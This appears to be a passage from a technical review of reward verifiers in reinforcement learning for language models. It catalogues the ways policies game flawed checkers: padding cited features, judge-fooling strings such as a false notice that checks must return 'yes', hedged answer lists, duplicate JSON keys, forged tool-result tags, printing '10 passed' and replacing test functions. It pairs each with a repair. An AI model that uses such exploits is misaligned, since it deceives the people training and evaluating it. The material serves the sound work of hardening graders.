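| Checks only whether the relevant features are present | 0.193 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Extraction noise, 5% per feature | 0.080 | Pessimistic | 0.821 |
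| Extraction noise, 15% per feature | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Extraction noise, 30% per feature | 0.351 | Pessimistic | 0.641 |
| Uses an old version of the rules | 0.066 | Pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell similar features apart | 0.036 | Optimistic | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model extracts the cited features | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |

Versions with a small selection error did little or no harm, even when their scores were far off. The outdated rules gave scores more than 0.3 too low at the end of training, but the policy still learned about as well as the controls.

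The policy exploited the two verifiers that looked only for sufficient or relevant features by citing more and more features, since citing nearly everything always passes. One run's reported score was 0.940, but its true score was 0.667. This is the same exploit as answering "What is 2+2?" with a list of all the numbers up to 100. The verifier that checked only for "allowed" or "blocked" failed because every response already contained the right word, so 137 of 150 steps produced no update.

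The extraction noise is the closest match to an unreliable answer extractor. For each feature in a response, the damaged extractor had a fixed probability of misreporting whether the model had cited it. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of responses, and the policy trained at that rate ended up worse than it began. Anyone whose extractor pulls out several items should measure errors per response as well as per item.

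The optimiser also mattered. With an earlier training recipe that had smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no limit on the size of an update, the run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083. But one run on the exact reward also fell to 0.401 under that recipe, so the noise was not the only problem.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic verifiers do about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones per unit of selection error that reaches the policy. That figure depends on a correction for steps with no update. Before the correction, the 15% noise and the sufficiency check had nearly equal selection errors and did nearly equal damage. The direction of a verifier's error is perhaps more useful for predicting what a failure will look like. A pessimistic verifier reports scores below the true ones, which makes the problem visible, whereas the padded explanations had almost perfect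 reported scores.

In a repeat of the experiment with different software and a second model, the sufficiency check did harm in all ten runs, and in seven of them the harm was larger than chance would easily explain. The harm was between 0.017 and 0.096, much smaller than the earlier figure of about 0.218, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. The selection error can help rank defects, but it can't yet predict how many points will be lost to each one.

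### Predicting which loophole comes first

A verifier can have a dozen loopholes, and a policy can only exploit those it happens to stumble on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined these two facts in one number, which they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the trigger × probability that the verifier accepts the trigger

A trigger's exposure is the number of false rewards it would earn per step at the start of training. The trigger with the highest exposure was predicted to be exploited first.

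They tested 14 families of strings that judge models sometimes accept as a correct answer. The strings included a lone opening brace, random characters, the word "True", "Thought process:" with nothing after it, a verdict written in look-alike letters, and a false notice that all checks must return "yes". They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each string on 471 mathematics problems.

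The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost never produced such strings by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses fell into any of the families. So before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that contained the strings at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, and rotated which strings got which rate. This makes the test artificial but also a real experiment, because they could change how often the policy wrote a string without changing the judge.

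In 12 of their 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit a string, and each time it was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right string in six of those 12 runs, and the policy's own frequency alone in two. In six more runs, they planted only two strings, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures, and exposure was right in all six. For instance, one judge accepted a claim of authority 61% of the time and a bare assertion of correctness 90% of the time, but the policy produced the claim of authority in 2.1% of responses and the bare assertion in only 0.6%. Multiplying these rates by the 256 responses per step gives exposures of about 3.3 for the claim of authority and 1.4 for the bare assertion. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60.

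The policy learned to exploit strings only on hard questions, where the lowest exposure that led to exploitation was 1.92. On questions that the untrained model usually solved, it exploited none, even at exposures as high as 9.4. The advantage formula explains at least part of this difference. An accepted string received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard questions because fewer other responses were rewarded. A string also becomes more frequent only if the verifier accepts it more often than the policy's average response. In one run, the judge accepted a string 30% of the time, but the string did not spread because the judge accepted 26% of all responses.

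These were tests of judges, but it was the extractor, an auxiliary component, that let the strings through. It sent the judge the contents of the last non-empty box or, if there was no box, the last 1,000 characters of the response. None of the planted strings had a box, so they all reached the judge through this fallback. An extractor that rejected responses without a box would have blocked them all, at least until the policy learned to put the string inside a box.

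### How much noise training tolerates

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other on this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems. They treated all the responses to a question as a group and, with a fixed probability, reversed every test result in the group. Average scores stayed within one point of clean training with up to 20% of groups reversed, fell about two points below it at 30%, and dropped sharply at 40%. At 20%, the uncertainty is larger than the measured effect, and the true difference could be anywhere from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

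This tolerance is unsurprising, because reversing all the rewards in a group just reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one, so at 20% the policy still gets 60% of the signal on average, with the correct sign. Corrupting individual responses was worse. At a rate of only 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training, though with just two runs. When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the test results, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the reported reward kept rising.

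Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion. Earlier research had found that a model trained on entirely wrong reference answers could come within 5% of one trained on clean data on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang rechecked those answers and removed 16.4% of them as possibly right. Some had been marked wrong because an equivalence check failed to recognise right answers in another format, and these false negatives helped make noise look harmless. After the cleanup, training on wrong answers lowered accuracy by 8% to 10% and did no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box.

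The same was true in real data. Of 600 database questions from a popular training set, 372 had errors, and models trained on the uncorrected version were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. Algorithms meant to compensate for noise didn't help, even one given the true error rates.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflicting results to different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so there was nothing consistent to learn, and they say this doesn't model a verifier's lasting blind spots. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded errors that the model already tended to make. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

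This seems right. The two results are also closer than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang report a loss of 1.5% with 10% of the answers wrong, not far from what the other team saw at the same rate. The disagreement is about high error rates, where it matters a great deal whether the errors are consistent.

Some cases in the synthesis fit neither headline. Weak tests for Python problems made systematic errors that raised the training reward by more than eight points, but the policy never learned to produce those errors. The false rewards didn't spread over 800 steps, and held-out accuracy didn't change. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had their rewards flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so they don't establish 20% or any other figure as a safe level of noise for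 a different family.

### Putting the defects in order

Exposure is often easier to estimate for an auxiliary component than for a judge. Ordinary code usually either always accepts a given trigger or never does, so one only needs to count how often the starting policy produces it. Lyu and colleagues did this with 4,000 responses, about 5% as many as one of their training runs generated.

The estimate should also account for the length of the run. In their main runs, a string had earned between 234 and 804 false rewards by the time its use began to rise rapidly. The once-in-10,000 trigger would appear about 500 times in a run the size of R1-Zero's, but would earn only about 15 rewards in 300 steps of the same size. Nobody has tested whether rewards spread that thinly add up in the same way, so it would be prudent to assume they do.

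Among triggers with similar exposure, designers should first address those that come with wrong answers, because they can cause a collapse. The missing extractor in the "2+2" example is one of these, since a policy that is unsure of a sum may well mention several numbers. A tolerance that accepts near misses is somewhat less urgent if it is symmetric. PyTorch's comma-deleting fallback, which turns `1, 2` into 12, can probably wait, because a policy that can supply the right digits in the right order has nearly solved the problem. False negatives on a single notation can also wait if the designer doesn't mind the policy abandoning that notation, but not if they block every right answer to some type of question.

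The order in which training will exploit the remaining defects has to be worked out again after each repair. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one string blocked, and in all four the policy exploited another. Blocking the string that had come first delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another. In three of the four runs, exposure correctly predicted which string the policy would exploit, whether that was a replacement or the same string as before. Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens later in a run, because if the policy is still producing a string that the judge accepts more often, that string can overtake the first one.

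## Extracting and comparing answers and tool calls

When a rule-based checker accepts an answer, the answer is usually right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics questions in which at least 99% of accepted answers were correct. But on average the same checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers, and 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. These rates come from fixed sets of responses, so they may change during training.

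### Choosing which text counts as the answer

An extractor needs a rule for finding the answer in a response. The table lists five common rules and, for each, an output it accepts when the reference answer is 12.

| Rule | Output that passes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Any number may match | "It is one of 0, 1, 2, 3 … 20" | Extract one answer before comparing |
| First number | "12 was my first guess, but the answer is 15" | Remove the reasoning and read a marked answer |
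| Last number | "The answer is 15. I ruled out 12" | Require a marker |
| Last box | `\boxed{15}`, followed later by `\boxed{12}` | Reject a response whose boxes differ |
| Text after the last "Answer:" | `Answer: 7 = 12` | Allow only a single value after the marker |

The first rule is the most dangerous because it rewards hedging. Suppose 12 is right with probability 0.4 and 13 with probability 0.3. A policy that answers only 12 gets the reward 40% of the time, while one that lists both gets it 70% of the time. Under the other four rules, the code reads one position in the text, so listing more numbers can't raise the success rate above 40%. Those rules can still reward a response whose stated conclusion is wrong, but writing such responses doesn't increase the policy's expected reward.

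If the reasoning is still in the text, the first-number rule rewards a policy for answering before it has worked anything out. The last-number rule mostly produces false negatives, since "12, as shown in step 3" yields 3. Requiring an answer marker avoids both problems, and it removed more false positives than any other fix Ray tried on a loose arithmetic extractor.

Responses with several marked answers need a policy decision as well as code. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, had eight people grade model responses, and their instructions are a reasonable specification:

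- If a response gives an answer and then derives a different one, grade the later one.
- If it keeps changing its answer or never settles, mark it wrong.
- If it is irrelevant to the question but happens to contain the right answer, mark it wrong.
- If a multiple-choice response pairs a letter with the text of another option, grade the text.

Extracting the last boxed answer follows only the first instruction. A program can approximate the second by rejecting any response whose marked answers disagree, as Ray's fix does. A policy then gets no reward if it boxes a wrong answer and later boxes the correct one. This is probably acceptable in training, because the policy can learn to wait until it has finished before boxing an answer. It would be a poor rule for evaluating someone else's model, which has had no chance to learn it.

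### What a normaliser throws away

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) is a mathematics verifier adapted from verl's. By default it keeps the last 300 characters of the response and takes the rest of the line after the last "Answer:". It then discards everything before the last equals sign, removes spaces, deletes about 40 words and symbols such as "hours" and "dollars", and drops the commas if only digits remain. It normalises the reference answer in the same way and requires the two strings to be identical.

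This handles the ticket question from earlier well. `1,200 dollars`, which PyTorch's string fallback rejects, becomes 1200. Other answers fare worse:

| Reference | Text after "Answer:" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `1,3` (two solutions) | `13` | Accepted, because both become 13 |
| `5 hours` | `5 minutes` | Accepted, because both become 5 |
| `hours` | `minutes` | Accepted, because both become empty |
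| `3.14` | `3,14` | Rejected, because the response becomes 314 |
| `12` | `12.` | Rejected, because the full stop stays |

The code does guard against one failure, a missing answer matching an empty reference. If it finds no "Answer:", it returns the placeholder "[INVALID]" instead of an empty string. This doesn't help in the third row, because the normaliser creates the empty strings after extraction.

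The hedge `$12$ or $13$` is also accepted as 12, because the normaliser keeps only the first formula between dollar signs on the answer line. The extractor, however, takes the last answer line when there are several. This inconsistency is easy to miss when reading either function alone.

These results follow from the code, not from a training run. A policy would gain most from the unit rule, since it would never need to learn whether an answer should be in hours or minutes. The fix is to determine what type of answer the question calls for before deleting anything. The grader can then compare a quantity's value and unit separately, and the parser can keep the commas between list elements. In a single number, the parser can treat a comma as a thousands separator only if exactly three digits follow it.

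The code also has an optional strict mode, which reads only the last box and compares it with the reference without normalisation. This mode searches only the last 100 characters of the response. According to a comment in the same file, the longest answer in MATH-500 is 159 characters long. A policy that boxed that answer correctly would get no reward, because the opening of the box would fall outside the searched text.

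### Testing a verifier with rewritten answers

Reading code finds such cases one at a time. Esther Xin's September 2026 audit, *Where the Verifier Fails*, looks for them systematically through metamorphic testing. This means changing an input in a way whose effect on the correct output is known, and checking whether the program behaves accordingly. Researchers usually test models this way, but Xin tested the verifiers.

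Rewriting a reference answer g can reveal a verifier's errors. If a rewrite T preserves the meaning of g, T(g) is also correct, so rejecting it is a certain false negative. Xin calls such rewrites certified-equivalent. One example is replacing `\frac{1}{2}` with `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which displays the same fraction in a larger size. If T changes the meaning, for instance by adding 1, accepting T(g) is a certain false positive. These tests need no hand grading or GPUs.

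Xin started from 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 from the GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math datasets and 2,000 synthetic, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the dataset answers. Applying 43 kinds of rewrite and running four verifiers produced 307,420 verdicts. Each check ran in its own process with a five-second limit. The table covers equivalent rewrites that fall within each verifier's intended use.

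| Verifier | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict | Accepted, of those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode (the default) | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The spread of 41.3 points slightly overstates how much the verifiers differ on the same input, because they have different intended uses and their rates cover different numbers of rewrites (28,570 for the string normaliser and 22,953 for the plain-expression mode). Without the synthetic answers, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%, which is still large, and the cascade moves just ahead of the string normaliser. Hugging Face, which publishes Math-Verify, had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted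 about 94% of its own reference answers. Xin's results suggest that this figure is specific to that program and set of answers, and is weak evidence about mathematics checking in general.

The middle column is coverage, the share of inputs on which the verifier returned any verdict:

coverage = (number accepted + number rejected) / number of inputs

The cascade failed only by returning no verdict, as it did for all 634 rewrites of sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions. For inputs like these, Xin reports the error rate as not available instead of 0%.

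Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX mode and 74.1% in its plain-expression mode. Both modes accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction when a full stop or line break followed it. Trimming spaces and final punctuation from both strings takes a few lines of code, whereas the LaTeX parsing problems that Hugging Face had blamed for its missing 6% would be hard to repair.

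About half of the rewrites in the test were changes to whitespace and punctuation, so the 93.0% partly reflects how many of them there were. LaTeX mode rejected 37.2% of these whitespace and punctuation rewrites. It rejected a similar share of the rewritten sets, 37.5%, but there were so few sets that they hardly affect the total. Xin says that real model outputs don't contain the rewrites in equal proportions, and trained no models. The audit shows that a harmless full stop can make a correct answer lose its reward, but not how often this happens in a training run.

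### Numerical tolerance

Exact comparison of numbers rejects rounded answers, so many checkers allow a small difference. The cascade in Xin's audit accepts an answer a for a reference r if the relative difference is at most one part in 10,000:

|a − r| / |r| ≤ 10⁻⁴

With a relative tolerance of 1/10,000, whether an off-by-one answer to a counting problem passes depends on the size of the count. If the reference is 1,000, the answer 1,001 fails because its relative difference is 1/1,000, ten times the tolerance. If the reference is 10,000, the answer 10,001 passes because the difference is exactly 1/10,000. For a reference of 1,000,000, every whole number within 100 passes, which makes 201 acceptable answers.

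Xin tested this with 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade accepted all 206 answers whose reference was 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 whose reference was smaller, so its average false positive rate of 16.0% is misleading for both groups. The other three verifiers rejected all 1,287 answers.

The same tolerance is too strict for some rounded decimals. *TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) includes a question about two workers who would take 12 and 14 days to do a job alone. Together they would take 84/13 days, or about 6.4615, but the dataset's reference answer is 6.46. The exact fraction differs from the reference by about 2.4 parts in 10,000, so a checker with this tolerance would reject it, even though the checker would accept 10,001 for 10,000.

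A better rule compares whole numbers exactly and, for decimals, rounds the response to as many places as the reference has. A response of 84/13 then rounds to 6.46 and passes. The precision must come from the reference or the question, never from the response. If the code rounded the reference to match the response, "6" would pass for 6.46, and a policy could make every question easier by writing fewer digits.

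A tolerance of one part in 10,000 still requires roughly the first four digits, so a policy has to do most of the calculation. The plateaus described earlier came from a much wider tolerance of 10%. Nobody appears to have trained a policy against Xin's cascade, but a dataset with many large counts would be a poor choice for this.

### Symbolic comparison

Symbolic comparison treats the response as an expression and tests whether it equals the reference. It accepts equivalent forms that string comparison would reject, such as `10^3` for 1000, but it also accepts unevaluated expressions. If asked for 17 × 23, a policy could put `17*23` in the box, and the checker would do the multiplication and match the result to the reference answer, 391.

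If the grader only tests symbolic equality, a policy could copy the expression in the question and earn full reward. On harder problems, it could box an unsimplified sum or the formula for a probability, which the designer may or may not want to accept. If the question asks for a number, the parser should accept only a numeral or a simple fraction before the symbolic test runs. If it asks for an expression, equality alone may not be enough. When the task is to factor a polynomial, for example, the unfactored polynomial always equals the right answer. This reasoning is based on how symbolic comparison works, not on an observed training run.

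### How policies adapt to rejected answers

The box habit mentioned earlier comes from training runs by Chen and colleagues. They had first built xVerify, a family of language models trained to read a whole response and decide whether its answer matches the reference. On their test set, the 7-billion-parameter version correctly judged 97.5% of answers. Math-Verify correctly judged 86.7% of answers to mathematics questions but accepted none of the correct answers to classification questions, such as whether a review is positive.

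They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, once with Math-Verify as the reward and once with xVerify. Under Math-Verify, the policies learned to consistently append a box to their answers. Human graders checked the trained models' answers on seven benchmarks. Qwen averaged 73.0% after training with xVerify and 72.2% with Math-Verify, while Llama averaged 61.2% and 60.4%, respectively. Qwen did better with Math-Verify on two of the benchmarks.

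Chen and colleagues call the policy's use of boxes reward hacking. That seems too strong if the boxed answer is correct, because the policy has only learned a notation that its checker can parse. Boxing may even explain why the final gap was so small, since Math-Verify misses fewer answers once they are in boxes. But the policy spends part of its training learning the notation, and the xVerify runs did start higher and converge in fewer steps. Stating the required format in the prompt would probably recover some of that time with no drawback.

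A policy can't adapt so easily when the rejected form is part of the answer. Xu and colleagues collected about 226,000 boxed answers rejected by Prime Verifier, the rule-based checker from the work in which Cui and colleagues described exact matching as unhackable. For 38.5% of these answers, two language models independently classified the answer as correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in either the response or the reference. "Odd" failed to match "any odd number of participants", and `w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1` failed to match `16,3,1,1`. Formatting was the second most common cause, and the third was notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

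This ranking differs from Xin's because it comes from real responses, and it is the better guide for choosing what to repair first. Some of the categories are debatable, such as 1.3% for 1.27%, which a designer might reasonably reject.

During training, about 20% of responses at each step were false negatives. Early on, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for half of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. On the remaining 15%, the policy had solved the problem at least once, but all its rewards were zero and so were its advantages. Part of the explanation is that a checker that can't read one correct answer to a question often can't read the others. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checking failures among eight responses to the same question, although shared difficulty may account for part of it.

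### Rechecking only the rejections

Xu and colleagues addressed this with TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers the rules have rejected. It receives the question, the reference and the extracted answer, and it replies "True" or "False". They trained it on 159,000 examples, half of them false negatives and half real errors. Because TinyV runs only on rejected answers, it added only 6% overhead to training. A version that reasoned before replying did about as well but raised the training time from 18.7 to 53.7 hours.

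The table compares policies trained on the same kind of questions with and without TinyV. Xu and colleagues chose the 250 questions in HardVerify-Math because the answers are hard to check.

| Starting model and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.64% | 72.40% | 44.58% | 31.65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.68% | 73.40% | 43.37% | 32.40% |
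| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.65% | 79.80% | 48.19% | 38.04% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.08% | 80.80% | 53.01% | 37.00% |

The gain is large on HardVerify-Math but averages only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second across the other three benchmarks. Grading may explain part of the difference, because a language model graded HardVerify-Math and Prime Verifier graded the rest. A policy that TinyV has rewarded for unusual notation will sometimes lose marks for it under Prime Verifier. The training questions were also known to produce false negatives, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

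An alternative is to train only on questions with simple numerical answers, which are easier to check. Xu and colleagues tried this with questions from the DeepScaleR dataset, but the resulting Qwen2.5-7B model did worse on questions whose answers are harder to write down. It scored 53.01% on HardVerify-Math, below even the rules-only model in the table.

TinyV can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so its mistakes either leave a right answer rejected or accept a wrong one. A policy can send it wrong answers at will, because every answer the rules reject goes to TinyV next. TinyV receives only the contents of the box, not the argument around it, which limits the policy's ability to exploit it but also means it can't correct the rejection of a right answer that has no box. Anyone using this arrangement should log TinyV's acceptances separately and check a sample by hand during training.

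### Tool calls and repeated keys

A model that uses tools writes a request, and a program outside the model runs it. The request is usually in JSON, a text format that stores data as pairs of keys and values. JSON has a grammar, which makes tool calls look easier to match than mathematics, but the grammar doesn't specify what a repeated key means.

Suppose a policy answers questions with a search tool, and the designer wants it to request at most five results per search. One component checks the limit, and another runs the search. The policy writes:

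`{"tool": "search", "query": "ticket prices", "max_results": 3, "max_results": 100}`

A policy can write a search call that gives the number of results twice, first as 3 and then as 100. Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last value of a repeated key, so a search program that uses it returns 100 results. If the limit check uses a parser that keeps the first value, it reads 3 and approves the call. The policy then gets more results than the limit allows, even though each component worked as written.

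Using the same parser in both components would fix this, but only until someone replaced one of them. Ray instead fixes it by rejecting repeated keys. Python's parser can do this if the programmer gives it a function that receives every key and value before the parser discards any. Every later component should then use the resulting object, as with the ticket pipeline's single parser.

### Objects found inside prose

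Another defect on Ray's list is a validator that searches the whole response for something that looks like a JSON object. In a task whose correct action is to email Ana, the policy might write, "I could send `{"tool": "send_email", "to": "ana"}`, but I don't have her permission, so I won't." The validator would find the object and record a correct call, although the policy declined to make one.

If a validator accepts an output when any call in it matches, a policy could exploit this by listing several candidate calls, just as it could list the numbers from 0 to 20 when the answer is a number. The pattern used to extract calls can also be wrong. If it stops at the first closing brace, it cuts off any call whose arguments contain another object. A pattern that runs to the last closing brace instead joins two separate calls into one string that can't be parsed.

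Ray's repair requires the entire call to be a single JSON object. Many models wrap JSON in a code block or introduce it with a sentence, so this rule will reject some valid calls at first. The pipeline can define a field for the call and allow free text outside it, as long as the code never searches that text for a call.

Ray demonstrated these defects with constructed outputs and small local searches, and trained no language model. The repeated key and the embedded object are confirmed weaknesses in the verifiers tested, but this work gives no evidence of a policy discovering them. The closest measurement in Gupta and Joshi is of 13 already trained frontier models, which exploited script-based graders of tool use at rates from 0% to 22.3%. This shows that some capable models do exploit such flaws, though the measurement also covers flaws other than parsing.

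### Tool results that the policy wrote itself

A response with tools contains text from both the policy and the program running the conversation (the harness). When the policy writes a tool call, the harness pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result between special tags and lets the policy continue. If the pipeline later joins everything into one string, that string doesn't record which parts came from the policy and which came from the harness.

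A policy can skip the tool call and instead write the opening result tag, an invented result that supports its answer, and the closing tag. A reward function that counts result tags to check that the policy did some research will count the fabricated one. A check that the final answer appears in a retrieved document will also pass, because the policy wrote the document itself.

Trainers normally leave tool results out of the update because the policy didn't produce them. If the code finds those results by searching for tags, it will also leave out any result the policy forged. Training could then still reinforce the tokens around the forgery without correcting the forgery itself.

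The fix is for the harness to store the conversation as separate segments, label each with its source, and take tool results only from its own log of tool runs. The harness can also end the response if the policy produces a result tag. Escaping the tag is a weaker fix because every later component has to handle the escaped form the same way.

Forged result tags are not on Ray's list, and the argument against trusting them is based on the design of the loop. Similar behavior did appear in training, however. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded the word "python", their policies wrote code and made up its output. The experiment shows that a policy can come to routinely invent program output if nothing checks it, but not that it will learn to forge tags, because the reward came from the keyword.

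### Printed text as proof of success

Programming tasks raise the same question of authorship, because a harness often grades a submitted program by what it prints. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds two numbers, and the harness accepts any submission whose output contains "5" for the inputs 2 and 3. A program that prints "5" without defining the function passes. If the harness instead runs a test suite and searches its log for "10 passed", a submission can print "10 passed" itself.

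Ray's fix for the first case is to call the function and compare its return value with the expected one. For the second, the test runner should write its results somewhere the submitted code cannot write, and the pipeline should treat missing results as a failure. The exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, is weak evidence by itself, because a submission that exits with the success code before the tests begin looks the same as one that passed them.

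The closest case from training is the LeetCode experiment described at the start, in which the policy replaced the test function with its own. The policy tampered with the tests rather than exploiting misread output, but the two can be hard to separate because both depend on the submitted program running in the same process as its tests. Moving the tests to a separate process helps against both, but if the harness still decides the result by searching the printed log, a program can pass by printing the right words.

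## Checking format and separating reasoning from the answer

An extractor that looks for an answer marker works only if the policy writes the marker, and a policy can quickly stop writing it when the reward doesn't require it. In a small 2026 experiment, one researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school arithmetic. The prompt asked for the final number inside answer tags, but the reward checked only whether the right number appeared anywhere in the response. Over 100 training steps, the share of responses with the tags fell from 39.0% to 6.2%.

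A format reward, like the one in DeepSeek-R1, rewards the policy for the layout of its response, so that the answer is easy to find and separate from the reasoning. The basic weakness of any format reward is that tags are much easier to produce than right answers. Some designers want the reward to cover language too. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, saw Chinese words appear in English responses during training and recommend a penalty for mixing languages, although a policy can fool a language detector, as OLMo did with langdetect.

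### Exploits of an early format check

Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from the characters' statements. Each puzzle has only one solution, so the answers are easy to grade. The researchers prompted the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its conclusion in another, and they checked the layout with a regular expression (a search pattern for text).

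They monitored the outputs throughout and kept finding behaviour that their early rules did not exclude. They then required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, the reasoning to be genuine, and the conclusion to be readable and extractable. The table pairs each behaviour with the rule that seems to cover it and lists what a simple pattern match could still let through.

| What the policy did | Rule that covers it | What could still pass |
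|---|---|---|
| Skipped the reasoning and answered directly | Each tag exactly once | Reasoning tags with almost nothing between them |
| Reasoned inside the answer tags | Extractable conclusion | A short argument around a well-formed answer |
| Guessed repeatedly without reasoning | Each tag exactly once, genuine reasoning | A list of guesses inside the reasoning tags |
| Added irrelevant nonsense to the answer | Readable conclusion | Nonsense inside the reasoning tags |
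| Arranged a right answer so that the extractor couldn't read it | Extractable conclusion | Nothing, but the right answer earns no reward |
| Went back to reasoning after answering | Tags in the right order | Untagged text after the answer |
| Repeated the question or wrote "thinking process here" | Genuine reasoning | Any filler that the rule's author didn't foresee |

The unreadable correct answer is a false negative rather than reward hacking, since the policy gains nothing from it. The filler phrase probably came from the prompt, which shows the layout with the words "reasoning process here" between the tags. The prompt also contains complete pairs of tags, so a checker that searches the whole conversation, not just the response, would find a valid layout every time.

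Code can verify the number and order of the tags exactly, but not whether the reasoning is genuine, and a regular expression can only reject known kinds of filler. Xie and colleagues call their final reward "nearly unhackable". The trained model's average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 0.19 to 0.89, so any remaining gaps in the reward did not prevent it from learning to solve them.

### Format as the only reward

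One GRPO run in the arithmetic experiment used the format check as the whole reward, and another weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. Each run used 100 training problems, eight responses per problem and a limit of 512 tokens per response. The researcher tested the policy on 50 problems every 20 steps and took the last number in each response as its answer.

| Reward | Format compliance, start to end | Accuracy, start to end |
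|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 to 1.000 | 0.228 to 0.025 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.390 to 0.062 | 0.258 to 0.335 |
| 0.7 accuracy + 0.3 format | 0.390 to 0.838 | 0.258 to 0.325 |

Under the format-only reward, compliance had reached 0.968 and accuracy had dropped to 0.060 by step 20, and neither changed much afterwards. Once all eight responses have the tags, they earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing more.

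The formula doesn't explain why accuracy fell in the first place, because careful working followed by tags earned as much reward as tags alone. The token limit may be part of the cause. A long solution can run out of tokens before it reaches the tags, so the reward favours short responses, and a model this small probably needs to write out its working to answer correctly.

This was a single run on a tiny model, so it can't show how often format rewards do this. But five consecutive accuracy readings at or below 0.060 are hard to attribute to chance.

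The researcher then checked the extractors themselves on 500 responses. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, identified the final answer that each response actually gave. On a sample of 50 it agreed with hand labels 48 times, and both disagreements turned out to be mistakes in the hand labels. By this standard 140 responses were right and 360 wrong, which gives these error rates:

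| Extraction rule | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right number anywhere | 15.8% | 3.6% |
| Last number | 1.4% | 8.6% |
| Number inside the answer tags | 0.6% | 68.6% |

The tag rule missed so many right answers because the untrained model often left out the tags. But as a training reward, the last-number rule gave the worst result. On 50 test problems, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, the policy trained on the last-number rule solved 32%. The untrained model and the policy trained on the "anywhere" rule each solved 46%, and the policy trained on the tag rule solved 48%.

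The gap between 32% and 46% is only seven problems from one run each, which is weak evidence that training with an accurate extractor produces a worse model. The order also changed when the researcher sampled responses as in training and graded them by the last number. The tag rule then came last of the three at 28.2%, and the last-number rule scored 32.5%.

### Adding, gating and multiplying

Designers can combine format and correctness in several ways. R1-Zero's reward adds them with equal weight. Xie and colleagues give +1 or −1 for format, then add +2 for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, or −2 for a missing or unreadable one.

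*ToTRL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sudoku and letter-arithmetic puzzles, checking each response's format before grading its answer. Responses that failed any format check got −1 without having their answers graded. The rest got +1 if they listed every solution and no others, and −1 otherwise.

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, use a product for models that answer questions about images:

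reward = 0.9 × (judging × thinking × answer) + 0.1 × format

Here "judging" records whether the policy correctly decided that a question needed reasoning, and "thinking" is a judge model's score for the reasoning.

The next table applies each scheme to four kinds of response, assuming that the extractor can find an answer outside the tags under the added and product schemes, that the product scheme's judging and thinking scores are perfect, and that Xie and colleagues' scheme treats a badly formatted answer as unreadable.

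| Response | Added, equal weights | Added, 0.7 and 0.3 | Format ±1 plus answer score | Gate | Product plus format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good format | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, good format | 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Right, bad format | 1 | 0.7 | −3 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, bad format | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

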